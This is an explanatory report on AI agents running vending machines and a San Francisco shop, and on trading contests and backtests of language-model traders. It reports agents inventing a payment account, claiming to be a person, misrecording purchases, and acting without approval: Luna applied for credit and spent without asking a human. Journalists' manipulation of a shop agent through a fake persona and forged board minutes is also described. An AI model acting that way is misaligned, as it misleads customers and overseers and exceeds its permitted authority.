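Anthropic found only one case in which the agent raised a price because of high demand, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus mandarins from $2.50 to $2.95. The agent kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer told it that the employee fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

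The agent did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk when someone asked for it, and it took up an employee's suggestion to offer pre-orders for unusual items. Pre-orders save working capital because the shop buys only what it has already sold. Anthropic's list of business mistakes doesn't include the most famous episode, in which the agent insisted it was a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

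### Newer models and more procedures

Anthropic reported on the second phase in December 2025. It had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had revised the agent's instructions. The agent now had a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, a web browser for comparing prices, and an inventory list that always showed what the agent had paid for each item.

It could also send customers a payment link before placing an order. If a customer pays first, the shop needs almost no money of its own to fill a special order and can't be left with a cube the customer no longer wants.

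Anthropic considers the new procedures among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent now had to look up the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as Claudius's chief executive and set sales targets. In one message, Seymour praised a day's revenue of $408.75, set a target of $15,000 for the quarter and banned prices with a margin below 50%, which normally means charging at least twice what an item cost. It also miscalculated the sales still needed to reach the target by about $64.

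The chief executive mostly changed the form of the shop's generosity.

| Concession to customers | After the chief executive arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | fell by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |

On the invented $3.00 product, a 25% discount costs the shop 75 cents and a full refund costs it $3.00, so the shop has to avoid four discounts to make up for one extra refund. The percentages alone therefore don't show whether Seymour saved money, because that depends on how many discounts and refunds there were.

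Seymour, the chief executive agent, rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, and they sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence." A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. It was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

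By the end of the period Anthropic reported on, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. This is a real improvement but a modest measure of success, because a week with a $5 profit counts as much as one with a $500 profit.

The improvement probably came mostly after the summer of 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published at the end of August, says that the company's seven machines at various firms had made more than $14,000 in total sales, but that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says that the vending business eventually became profitable. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better than the office machine, but the article gives no profit figures.

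### What caused the improvement?

These results don't show how much the newer models helped, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months. The company says there was no clean break between the two phases. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have helped separate the effects.

Anthropic notes that its employees had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so the shop might have lost less money even with the old model. Andon Labs also found that agents did better when staff or friendly customers reminded them to make a profit.

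How plausible each explanation is depends on the mistake. An agent is less likely to sell a cube at a loss by accident if the purchase price is always available to it, whatever model it runs on. The tools are a less convincing explanation for a drop in free gifts, because recognizing that a gift brings in no money doesn't require an inventory system.

### Who decided to expand?

By December 2025, the business had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Anthropic says it had the agent open the new locations because employees elsewhere felt left out. The shop expanded before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular products.

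Anthropic also added the agent that made branded goods. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave tungsten cubes itself, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit. This purchase, made by people rather than an agent, is the clearest case in Project Vend of spending on equipment to raise later earnings.

The agent's own investments were in inventory. It started selling metal cubes and offering pre-orders, both at customers' suggestion. Even for ordinary purchases, it could not pay by itself and had to check with a human first. A growing number of machines is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent would have chosen to put its earnings into growth.

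Andon Labs saw its agents try to enter new markets and find more customers, which it considered normal for a business. It saw no agent resist maintenance or shutdown. Some of the agents' enthusiasm for expansion was only talk. When a customer suggested selling gym memberships, the chief-executive agent in one deployment declared that $500 a month of imagined revenue, at "zero risk", would transform its empire.

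Other conversations suggest that the agents understood capital poorly. One agent running on Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1 in a Happy Hour sale. A customer proposed to buy a thousand of these credits and described the $1,000 as money to help the business grow. The agent's reply expressed delight at receiving so much capital. It had taken in $1,000 and promised $50,000 worth of goods, a loss of $49,000.

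At the same sale, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone finally asked whether the sale made financial sense, it calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It still listed the customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

If the agent had been scored only on cash in the bank, the credits would have raised its score that day, because its balance rose by $1,000 and didn't reflect the debt to the customer. Anyone judging the agent by its balance would need to subtract what it owed.

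At Anthropic, Claudius and Seymour were also ready to bet on the price of onions. An employee wanted to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, and Seymour offered 65 cents a pound, the middle of the price range it had found. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose above that, and the employee would pay it if the price fell below. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, so its expected profit was at best zero, and the Kelly stake on such a bet is zero. The deal failed only because another employee told the agents that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

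### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test both versions of the agent for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes two collapses in an article republished by To Vima.

The first version, running on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. After more than 140 messages, a reporter persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another journalist made up a company rule and told the agent that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging, so it set every price to zero.

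Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A marketing purchase would normally count as reinvestment, but with every price at zero, attracting more customers could only have emptied the machine faster.

A week into the trial, Anthropic brought in the second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its boss. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. The reporter who had invented the Soviet backstory then produced a document stating that the company existed to bring fun and joy to the newsroom, along with minutes of a fictitious board meeting that had suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Seymour eventually accepted this, and everything was free again.

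Both versions faced the same newsroom, so comparing them is more informative than comparing the phases at Anthropic. The comparison is still imperfect because the journalists had a week's practice before they met the second version. The second version's new tools were also designed for a different problem. Seeing what an item cost doesn't help an agent recognise forged board minutes, and obeying the board would have been right if it had been real.

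Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers to the public.

A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, resisted a similar trick. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* tested it before a conference in June 2026, and that it rejected a forged letter one of them sent on hotel stationery. But it lost track of several orders, recorded goods as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

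### A shop with $100,000

Andon Labs opened a much larger business, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report.

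The $100,000 for the shop was about seven times the vending machines' total sales by August 2025, so it didn't come from their profits. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs chose to open the shop and that its founders said they didn't expect to make much from it.

Within that plan, Luna had a lot of freedom. It chose the stock, set prices, found painters and contractors, and interviewed and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day and takes only strategic questions and problems such as broken tools to "the Board". Luna's account of its own independence isn't strong evidence, especially since Andon Labs has caught other agents making up tools and colleagues. A visiting reporter from SFGate, a San Francisco news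 site, thought Luna still needed people to approve its decisions.

Luna spent some of its money badly. It kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*, which relies on a newsletter, reports that Luna also spent $700 on prints of its own artwork and applied for a line of credit without asking a human.

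Luna applied for credit, which can let a business grow faster than its profits permit, but the shop was short of customers rather than cash. A loan would have let Luna buy more candles that weren't selling, and the shop would have owed interest. The application also doesn't show that Luna was set on expansion, because businesses arrange credit before they need it.

The early results were poor. *When an AI agent opens a new store* put revenue at only $2,000 in the shop's first weeks, and The Star reported a loss of $13,000 since the opening. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. In August, four months after the opening, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shop still hadn't made a profit.

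Observer reports that by May, Luna estimated the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, which would be a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. The actual loss may be larger. Two full-time workers at $22 an hour, the lower of the shop's two wages, would cost about $7,600 a month, and rent brings that to $15,100 before Luna buys any stock.

Luna also calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. That comes to $15,000 a month, enough to cover Luna's estimate of the shop's costs. But if the estimate leaves out stock, and goods cost half their sale price, the shop would need about $950 a day in sales to break even.

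In September, a screen in the shop showed that $60,000 remained, according to the SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop had lost $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month, close to the loss that Luna's own figures imply. At that rate, the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

Some of the poor performance comes from the design of the experiment. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost. The SFGate reporter had to buy a soda this way even though a human clerk was standing there, and Luna at first mistook the soda for a lollipop. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the clerk said the staff weren't pushing sales. A shop trying to maximize profit would probably use price tags and push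 sales.

Luna also forgot an attendance policy it had written. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company made the final decision. Stan quotes Petersson as saying that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Axel Backlund, the other founder, thinks Luna can do the separate jobs of a shopkeeper, such as buying goods, setting reasonable prices and finding staff, but may lack "a strategic element" needed to make a profit. The shop's accounts fit that view. Buying sensibly isn't enough when rent and wages are due every month. Luna would have to find something that people on Union Street want to buy, then spend more of its remaining money on that and less on candles.

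## How did agents size their bets in Alpha Arena?

Unlike Luna, a trading agent doesn't need to find customers, because on a busy exchange someone will nearly always take the other side of a trade. Its profit depends on which way it bets, how much it stakes and what it pays in fees. In the first season of Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the agents could stake many times what they owned. Two of the six made money, and the other four each lost much of the $10,000 they started with.

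The models were Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Nof1 gave them all the same prompt and market figures, without any news, and let them trade six cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange.

### Perpetual contracts, liquidation and fees

The agents traded perpetual contracts, which follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders go long if they expect the price to rise and short if they expect it to fall. One side regularly makes small payments to the other, which keeps the contract's price close to the coin's.

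To open a position, a trader deposits part of its value, called margin. The highest leverage setting in Alpha Arena was 20, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). At that setting, $1,000 of margin supports a $20,000 position, and a 5% move in the wrong direction would use up the margin. The exchange liquidates, or closes, the position shortly before that happens.

The leverage setting alone doesn't show how much an agent is risking. An agent with $10,000 that puts up $1,000 of margin at a setting of 20 holds a position worth twice its capital. If it puts up $5,000 at the same setting, the position is worth ten times its capital. The Kelly formula applies to this multiple.

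Exchanges charge fees on the full position, so leverage multiplies fees too. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, assumed a total fee of 0.09% of a position for opening and closing it. At that rate, an agent with a position ten times its capital would pay 0.9% of its capital each time it opened and closed one.

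According to Sina, Qwen made 43 trades during the season and Gemini made 238. If all of Gemini's trades had broken even before fees, a fee of 0.09% of each position would have cost it 19% of its money with positions equal to its account, and 66% with positions five times its account. Large positions can make fees expensive even for an agent that trades rarely. Under the same assumptions, Qwen's 43 trades would have cost it 32% with positions ten times its account.

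### A $67,000 bet on bitcoin

Nof1 describes a trade Claude made on 19 October, when its account was worth $10,259 and it already held a $12,387 position in a coin called XRP. Claude went long on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per bitcoin, a position of about $67,000, with a leverage setting of 20. Together, the two positions were worth 7.7 times as much as its account.

Claude set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss of $106,361, the price at which it would sell at a loss. Reaching the target would earn about $1,844, or 18% of the account, and hitting the stop would lose about $1,032, or 10%. The exchange would have liquidated the position at $103,972, less than 4% below the entry price, but the stop was set to sell before the price fell that far.

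Whether the bet was too large depends on the chance of reaching the target before the stop. If bitcoin was equally likely to drift up or down, that chance was about 36%, and the bet would have broken even on average. Risking 10% of the account matched the Kelly stake only if the chance was about 42%. Between 36% and 39%, the bet would have made money on average but reduced log growth. These figures ignore about $60 in fees and the XRP position, which probably added to the risk because cryptocurrencies often fall together.

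Claude rated its confidence at 0.72. If that were the probability of the trade succeeding, it would justify risking 56% of the account, more than five times what Claude risked. But Nof1 found that the models' confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded across the trial runs.

Claude held the position for almost 16 hours, through 443 consecutive checks, until the price reached the target and triggered an automatic sale at a profit. The harness didn't let agents add to or reduce a position, so they could reinvest their gains only by opening a new one.

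### How much did the prompt decide?

Fees dominated the results of Nof1's early trials because the agents traded too often and took gains too small to cover their costs. Nof1 therefore rewrote the prompt to require exit plans, encourage fewer but larger positions, introduce leverage, and tie the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. These changes partly explain the large bets in the contest.

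Under the same instructions, the models still behaved differently.

| Habit | One extreme | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Position size | Qwen largest | GPT-5 and Gemini often several times smaller |
| Stated confidence | Qwen highest | GPT-5 lowest |
| Number of trades | Gemini most | Grok usually fewest |
| Distance to stop and target | Qwen shortest | Grok and DeepSeek usually longest |
| Betting on falling prices | Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often | Claude rarely |

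Nof1 saw these patterns in several runs before the launch and again early in the season, so they are better evidence than the final ranking. But they come from the company's own write-up, which *LiveMACE* (2026), a later trading benchmark, notes was not peer-reviewed.

Qwen's large positions may come from its high confidence scores rather than a preference for risk. If the prompt tells a model to bet more when it is confident, a model that routinely reports high confidence will bet more. Testing this would require a second prompt that asks for the same decisions without mentioning confidence.

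Qwen's tight stops also limited its potential losses. A $60,000 position with a stop 1% away risks $600, the same as a $20,000 position with a stop 3% away. But the larger position costs three times as much in fees and loses more if the price jumps past the stop before the order goes through.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order, and misjudged the market's direction. Some agents hesitated when the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. The rankings also changed between runs.

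A much larger study suggests that instructions can largely determine an agent's leverage. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of agents that users set up to trade on Hyperliquid, mostly with $10,000 of pretend money at live prices. Users chose a risk level from one to five, and each extra level raised leverage by about 0.4. When users named a leverage figure in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely. Recent profits, market conditions and everything else the researchers measured had much less effect on bet size.

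### The final balances

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces the final balances posted by Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder. The table compares them with the balances implied by the percentage returns Sina published a year later.

| Model | Founder's figures | Sina's returns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
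| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |
| Average | $7,050 | $7,196 |
| Geometric mean | $6,425 | $6,543 |

Both sets of figures show the same winners, with GPT-5 last. ForkLog says the contest's website showed worse results than founder Azhang's list, but Sina's figures are worse only for Gemini and GPT-5, and better for Claude and Grok. The sets may differ because the winners had closed their positions when Azhang posted his list, while the other four accounts were still changing in value, but neither report confirms this. The order of the middle three models is therefore uncertain.

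The average is the right figure for someone who gave each of the six agents $10,000 and got back $42,298 in total. But if a single account went through the six results one after another, carrying its balance forward, it would shrink from $10,000 to $703. Six rounds at the geometric mean, a loss of about 36% each time, also leave $703, whereas six rounds at the average would leave $1,227.

The final balances also don't show large drawdowns. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 in profit, so its account had exceeded $23,000 before it fell to $10,489. After that drawdown of at least 54%, DeepSeek would have needed to more than double its money to get back to its peak. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that Qwen, the winner, had also more than doubled its starting sum around 27 October, so it lost at least 38% from its peak.

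### When a good bet loses money

Too much leverage can turn a good bet into a losing one, just as a 40% stake did on the 60/40 coin. An invented cryptocurrency that is equally likely to rise 6% or fall 5% each day gains 0.5% a day on average, so going long is a good bet. The table shows what happens at the Kelly leverage, about 1.67, and above it.

| Position divided by account | After a good day | After a bad day | After one of each |
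|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.67 | +10% | −8.3% | +0.8% |
| 3.33 | +20% | −16.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +30% | −25% | −2.5% |
| 10 | +60% | −50% | −20% |

If an agent's position is 3.33 times its capital, twice the Kelly level, its account ends where it started after equal numbers of good and bad days. At ten times its capital, the agent still gains 5% a day on average, but eight good days and eight bad ones turn $10,000 into $1,678. These figures assume that the agent resizes its position each day to keep it at the same multiple of the account. An agent that couldn't cut a losing position would get different results, and the exchange might liquidate the position after one bad day.

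The Kelly formula also calls for less leverage when prices swing more, but the agents Barton and colleagues studied did not lower theirs. The researchers sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been, and the median leverage setting was five in every group.

Agents took larger positions, in dollars, when volatility was higher. In the least volatile group, the median position was $3,500 and a typical hourly price swing was 0.31%, or about $11. In the most volatile group, the median position was $5,000 and a typical swing was 1.75%, or about $88. To justify this, an agent would need to expect far higher returns in volatile markets, but its median return there was worse.

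The exchange software liquidated only 205 of the 6,400 positions, or 3.2%, but these accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Real accounts would probably have had more liquidations, because the simulated accounts could fall about twice as far before being liquidated.

Asking the agents to work out the danger beforehand didn't help. Agents that stated how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. They found the risk concentrated among agents whose users had set them to follow price trends and trade as often as possible. These agents accounted for about 11% of positions and 62% of liquidations, while trend-following agents set to trade less often had no liquidations.

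### Four sets of instructions

Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded contracts tied to US technology shares, including Nvidia and Tesla, under four different sets of conditions. Each model received $10,000 for each condition, making $320,000 in all. ForkLog describes the conditions:

- New Baseline added market news, a memory and a chance for the agent to revise its own approach.
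- Monk Mode emphasised preserving capital.
- Situational Awareness showed each agent its rank and its rivals' results.
- Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade.

Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the agents together lost about a third of the money. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20, entered as an unnamed "mystery model", won with an average return of 12.11%. The other seven models must therefore have lost roughly 40% of their combined money.

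Grok won with a 12.11% return, which depended heavily on one account. It gained 34.59% in Situational Awareness, so its other three accounts averaged about 4.6%. The accounts continued trading after the official end on 3 December, which is why later reports give different balances. Aigazine put Grok at $11,139, less than the $11,211 that a 12.11% return implies.

An agent that can see it is leading has a reason to take less risk. In Situational Awareness, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Grok's lower count is consistent with that reasoning, but Sina points out that Grok may have traded less because of market conditions rather than because it saw its ranking. The number of trades is also a poor measure of risk, since one large bet can be riskier than hundreds of small ones.

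Monk Mode and Max Leverage are better tests of how well an agent follows instructions than of how much risk it prefers, because each tells the agent what attitude to take. It would be most useful to compare the same model's position sizes and drawdowns in all four conditions. If Qwen bet heavily even in Monk Mode, that would suggest a habit that persists despite an instruction to be careful. Comparing profits alone wouldn't settle the question, because each model had only one account per condition.

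Some habits carried over from cryptocurrencies to shares. Azhang told Business Standard that Claude still mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini still made bets on falling ones, and Qwen still used high leverage. However, Qwen made 1,418 trades in a single account, up from 43 in the whole first season. If each trade was a complete round trip with a position equal to the account, a 0.09% fee on each would have consumed 72% of the account's money even if the trades otherwise broke even. Nof1 had changed the market, the prompt and the data together, so we can't tell which change made Qwen trade so much more.

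Azhang concluded that language models can't yet make money on their own and need an elaborate harness and good data to have a chance. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it is building a system that lets people create their own trading agents. However, the contest results are consistent with his conclusion.

### How long would it take to show skill?

When DeepSeek and Qwen had both doubled their money, Ross wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often. It matched the best model's profit in about 10% of cases. The chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do that well is 47%. The market later reversed, and the models lost most of their gains.

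The usual statistical test compares a trader's average return with the uncertainty in that average. The ratio of the two is the t-statistic, and researchers commonly look for a value of about 2 before ruling out luck. For a trading record, it is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years:

t = Sharpe ratio × √years.

To reach a t-statistic of 2 in seventeen days, an agent would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9.3, which is 2 divided by 0.216, the square root of 0.047 years. Reaching the same t-statistic takes four years with a ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, and one year with a ratio of 2.

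The thousands of decisions each agent made don't solve this problem. Checking an account every three minutes gives a better estimate of how much its value swings, but its average growth over the season still depends only on the first and last balances. Frequent trading would help only if the agent had an edge on many separate bets, which would raise its Sharpe ratio.

The losses are weak evidence as well. If traders with no skill always held five times their capital in coins with an annual volatility of 60%, and paid no fees, the typical trader would lose about 19% over 17 days. About two-thirds of them would finish between $4,244 and $15,493. Four of the founder's six balances fall in that range, and the other two are less than $120 below it. So GPT-5 may have been no worse at predicting prices than Qwen. The losses do show that agents with no proven edge were taking enough risk to lose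 more than half their money in under three weeks.

Season 2 hadn't started by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans a longer contest that mainly tests its own models, with web search and more time to reason. It also wants to compare the agents with simple strategies such as buying a coin and holding it, which the first season didn't do. Running many copies of each model would help separate its usual habits from chance variation in its replies. But copies trading during the same few weeks all face the same market, so they would add much less evidence about skill than a longer record.

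## Do longer trading tests and controlled bets show the same handling of risk?

Agents handled risk very differently in longer trading tests and controlled bets. Some traders in Alpha Arena held positions several times as large as their accounts. In a longer test on US stocks, agents couldn't borrow and kept about half their money in cash. But on a simulated slot machine with losing odds, models went broke far more often when they could choose their own stakes.

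### Stocks, prediction markets and cash

Yu and colleagues' LiveTradeBench ran for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each of 21 models divided one account among 15 US stocks and cash, and another among contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a US recession. The models couldn't use leverage and paid no fees.

| Result | US stocks | Polymarket |
|---|---:|---:|
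| Best return | +6.3% | +20.5% |
| Average return | +3.6% | −22.1% |
| Worst return | +1.8% | −57.6% |
| Models that made money | 21 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Largest drawdown | 3.5% | 72.1% |

All 21 models made money, most likely because the market was rising. Yu and colleagues don't report an index fund's return over the same days, so their results don't show whether any agent beat the market.

General ability didn't predict returns. The researchers compared returns with scores from LMArena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. The rank correlation was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. With only 21 models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.38 about 9% of the time, so the Polymarket result is weak evidence that higher-scoring models do worse there.

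The models held different amounts of cash. Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20% of its account in cash, while GPT-5 almost always kept less than 10%. As a group, they invested more after prices had risen. Their average cash share fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days during an August rally in technology stocks, and most moved back towards cash when the market dropped on 10 October.

The Kelly formula gives a rough check on how much risk these accounts took. The best leverage is (μ − r)/σ², and an account at that leverage has a volatility of (μ − r)/σ, which is the Sharpe ratio of the trader's bets. GPT-5's stock account had an annual volatility of about 11%, which suits an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.11. Its Polymarket account had a volatility of 130%, which would need a ratio of 1.3, higher than most fund managers achieve. The formula is only approximate for contracts that pay all or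 nothing, but GPT-5 clearly took far more risk in the market where it had less reason for confidence.

### Half the money in stocks

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports a longer test with better comparisons. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies in replays of three periods. Each started with $100,000, made decisions once a week, paid trading costs and could hold up to ten stocks. The table compares the models' average returns in runs that hid company names and dates with the returns of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

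| Period | Range of the six models' average returns | SPY | SPY's drawdown | Agents' average share in stocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 crash and rebound | +0.9% to +25.4% | +17.2% | 33.7% | 49% |
| 2022 falling market | −8.4% to +1.4% | −18.6% | 24.5% | 44% |
| 2026 rising market | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% | 8.9% | 57% |

The agents lost less than SPY in 2022 mainly because they held less stock. Wang splits each return into the part that comes from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, and a remainder called alpha. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year and was not statistically significant in any of the 91 runs. When Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, the random choices did about as well.

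Holding half the money in cash is reasonable for an agent with no edge. In the earlier example of an asset that beats cash by 5% a year with 20% volatility, the Kelly position was 1.25 times the trader's capital. An agent with half its money in that asset holds 40% of the Kelly position, so it gets 64% of the extra growth that the full Kelly position would give, with 40% of the volatility.

The agents' timing was a bigger problem than their average caution. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the low on 23 March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. Selling as the market became more volatile fits the Kelly formula if expected returns haven't risen too, but the agents then missed much of the recovery. Barton and colleagues' cryptocurrency agents, by contrast, didn't lower their leverage in volatile markets. Wang's harness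 may explain some of the difference, because each prompt labelled the market "risk-on", "neutral", "uncertain" or "risk-off".

A simple trend-following rule beat every model's average, gaining 67.4% in the 2020 period and 19.0% in 2026. The comparison favors the rule because it was the best of five simple rules Wang tested. The other four earned less than SPY in 2026, and one lost money.

Even in this larger test, the ranking of the models is uncertain. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

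Instructions had a much clearer effect. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 points. Its largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which describes a live contest in stocks and cryptocurrencies, also found that the software around the model affected results more than the choice of model. An investor who wants a cautious agent may therefore do better to ask for caution in the prompt than to look for a cautious model.

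Other tests give little reason to think that Wang's agents were unusually poor traders. In *StockBench* (2025), agents traded Dow Jones stocks for four months without trading costs and rarely beat simple baselines. In early 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B traded each one for 21 days. Barton and colleagues found no sign that these agents could predict which way prices would move, although the test covered only one three-week period.

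Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The account also had a larger drawdown than SPY. Its return is weak evidence of how a language model manages money, because the account used fixed fallback rules in place of the language-model analysts.

### How a backtest can leak the future

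Wang's test is a backtest, which replays past prices to an agent as if they were new. Researchers can run the same period many times, but information from after the trading date can reach the agent in several ways.

An agent tested on past prices may remember what happened. Language models learn from text written before a training cutoff date, including old share prices and company news. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o recalled the S&P 500's closing values to within 1% for dates before its cutoff, but made much larger errors for later dates. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without showing it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for movements after its cutoff.

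*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that removing future data from the files an agent reads doesn't remove these memories. Hiding company names and dates makes the memories harder to use, but a model may fail to use them even when it sees the names. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the real names, and agents that saw the names mostly held more stock.

A backtest can also leak news to the agent before it was published. Suppose a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches news and prices by date alone lets the agent buy at the 4:00 p.m. price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet against the stock after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade with this mistake, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait for the next morning's price.

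*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes a similar problem with web search: an agent can find a page that was updated after the trading date. The list of available stocks can also reveal later information. Wang's 56 companies are large today, so the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk or failed. Buying equal amounts of all 56 at the start of 2020 would have returned 40.1% that year, more than twice SPY's return.

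These leaks have probably made many published agents look better than they are. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, which backtests strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), much of the agents' apparent alpha vanished when those tests controlled for look-ahead bias, meaning the use of later information, and for the omission of failed companies. But FINSABER's controls apply only to the data an agent receives, and Wang points out that the models have read about the years it replays, so some of the remaining alpha may come from memory. *Look-Ahead-Bench* cites another study in which most published agents failed to beat simple baselines after their training cutoffs.

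Leakage also makes it harder to judge an agent's attitude to risk. If an agent remembers a result well enough to be 90% sure of winning an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is 80% of its money. Someone who thinks the agent is guessing would call that stake reckless. Live trading avoids this problem, but a new model can't trade live on the same days as an old one.

### A slot machine that loses money

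An experimenter who sets the odds can see directly whether an agent bets too much. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the stake 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. The Kelly stake is therefore zero, and a player who only wants the highest expected balance shouldn't bet either.

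The models had to bet $10 each time in some games and could choose any stake from $5 to $100 in others. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed stakes and from about 5% to 72% with chosen stakes. After a loss, models that could choose raised the share of their balance that they bet by 58% on average. With a fixed $10 stake, that share rose by 10% because the balance had shrunk.

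Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely whether or not the model chooses them, so the researchers ran another version with three of the models. In one group of games, the models had to bet the maximum each time. In the other, they could bet any amount up to the same maximum. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

A further experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, shows where the danger lay.

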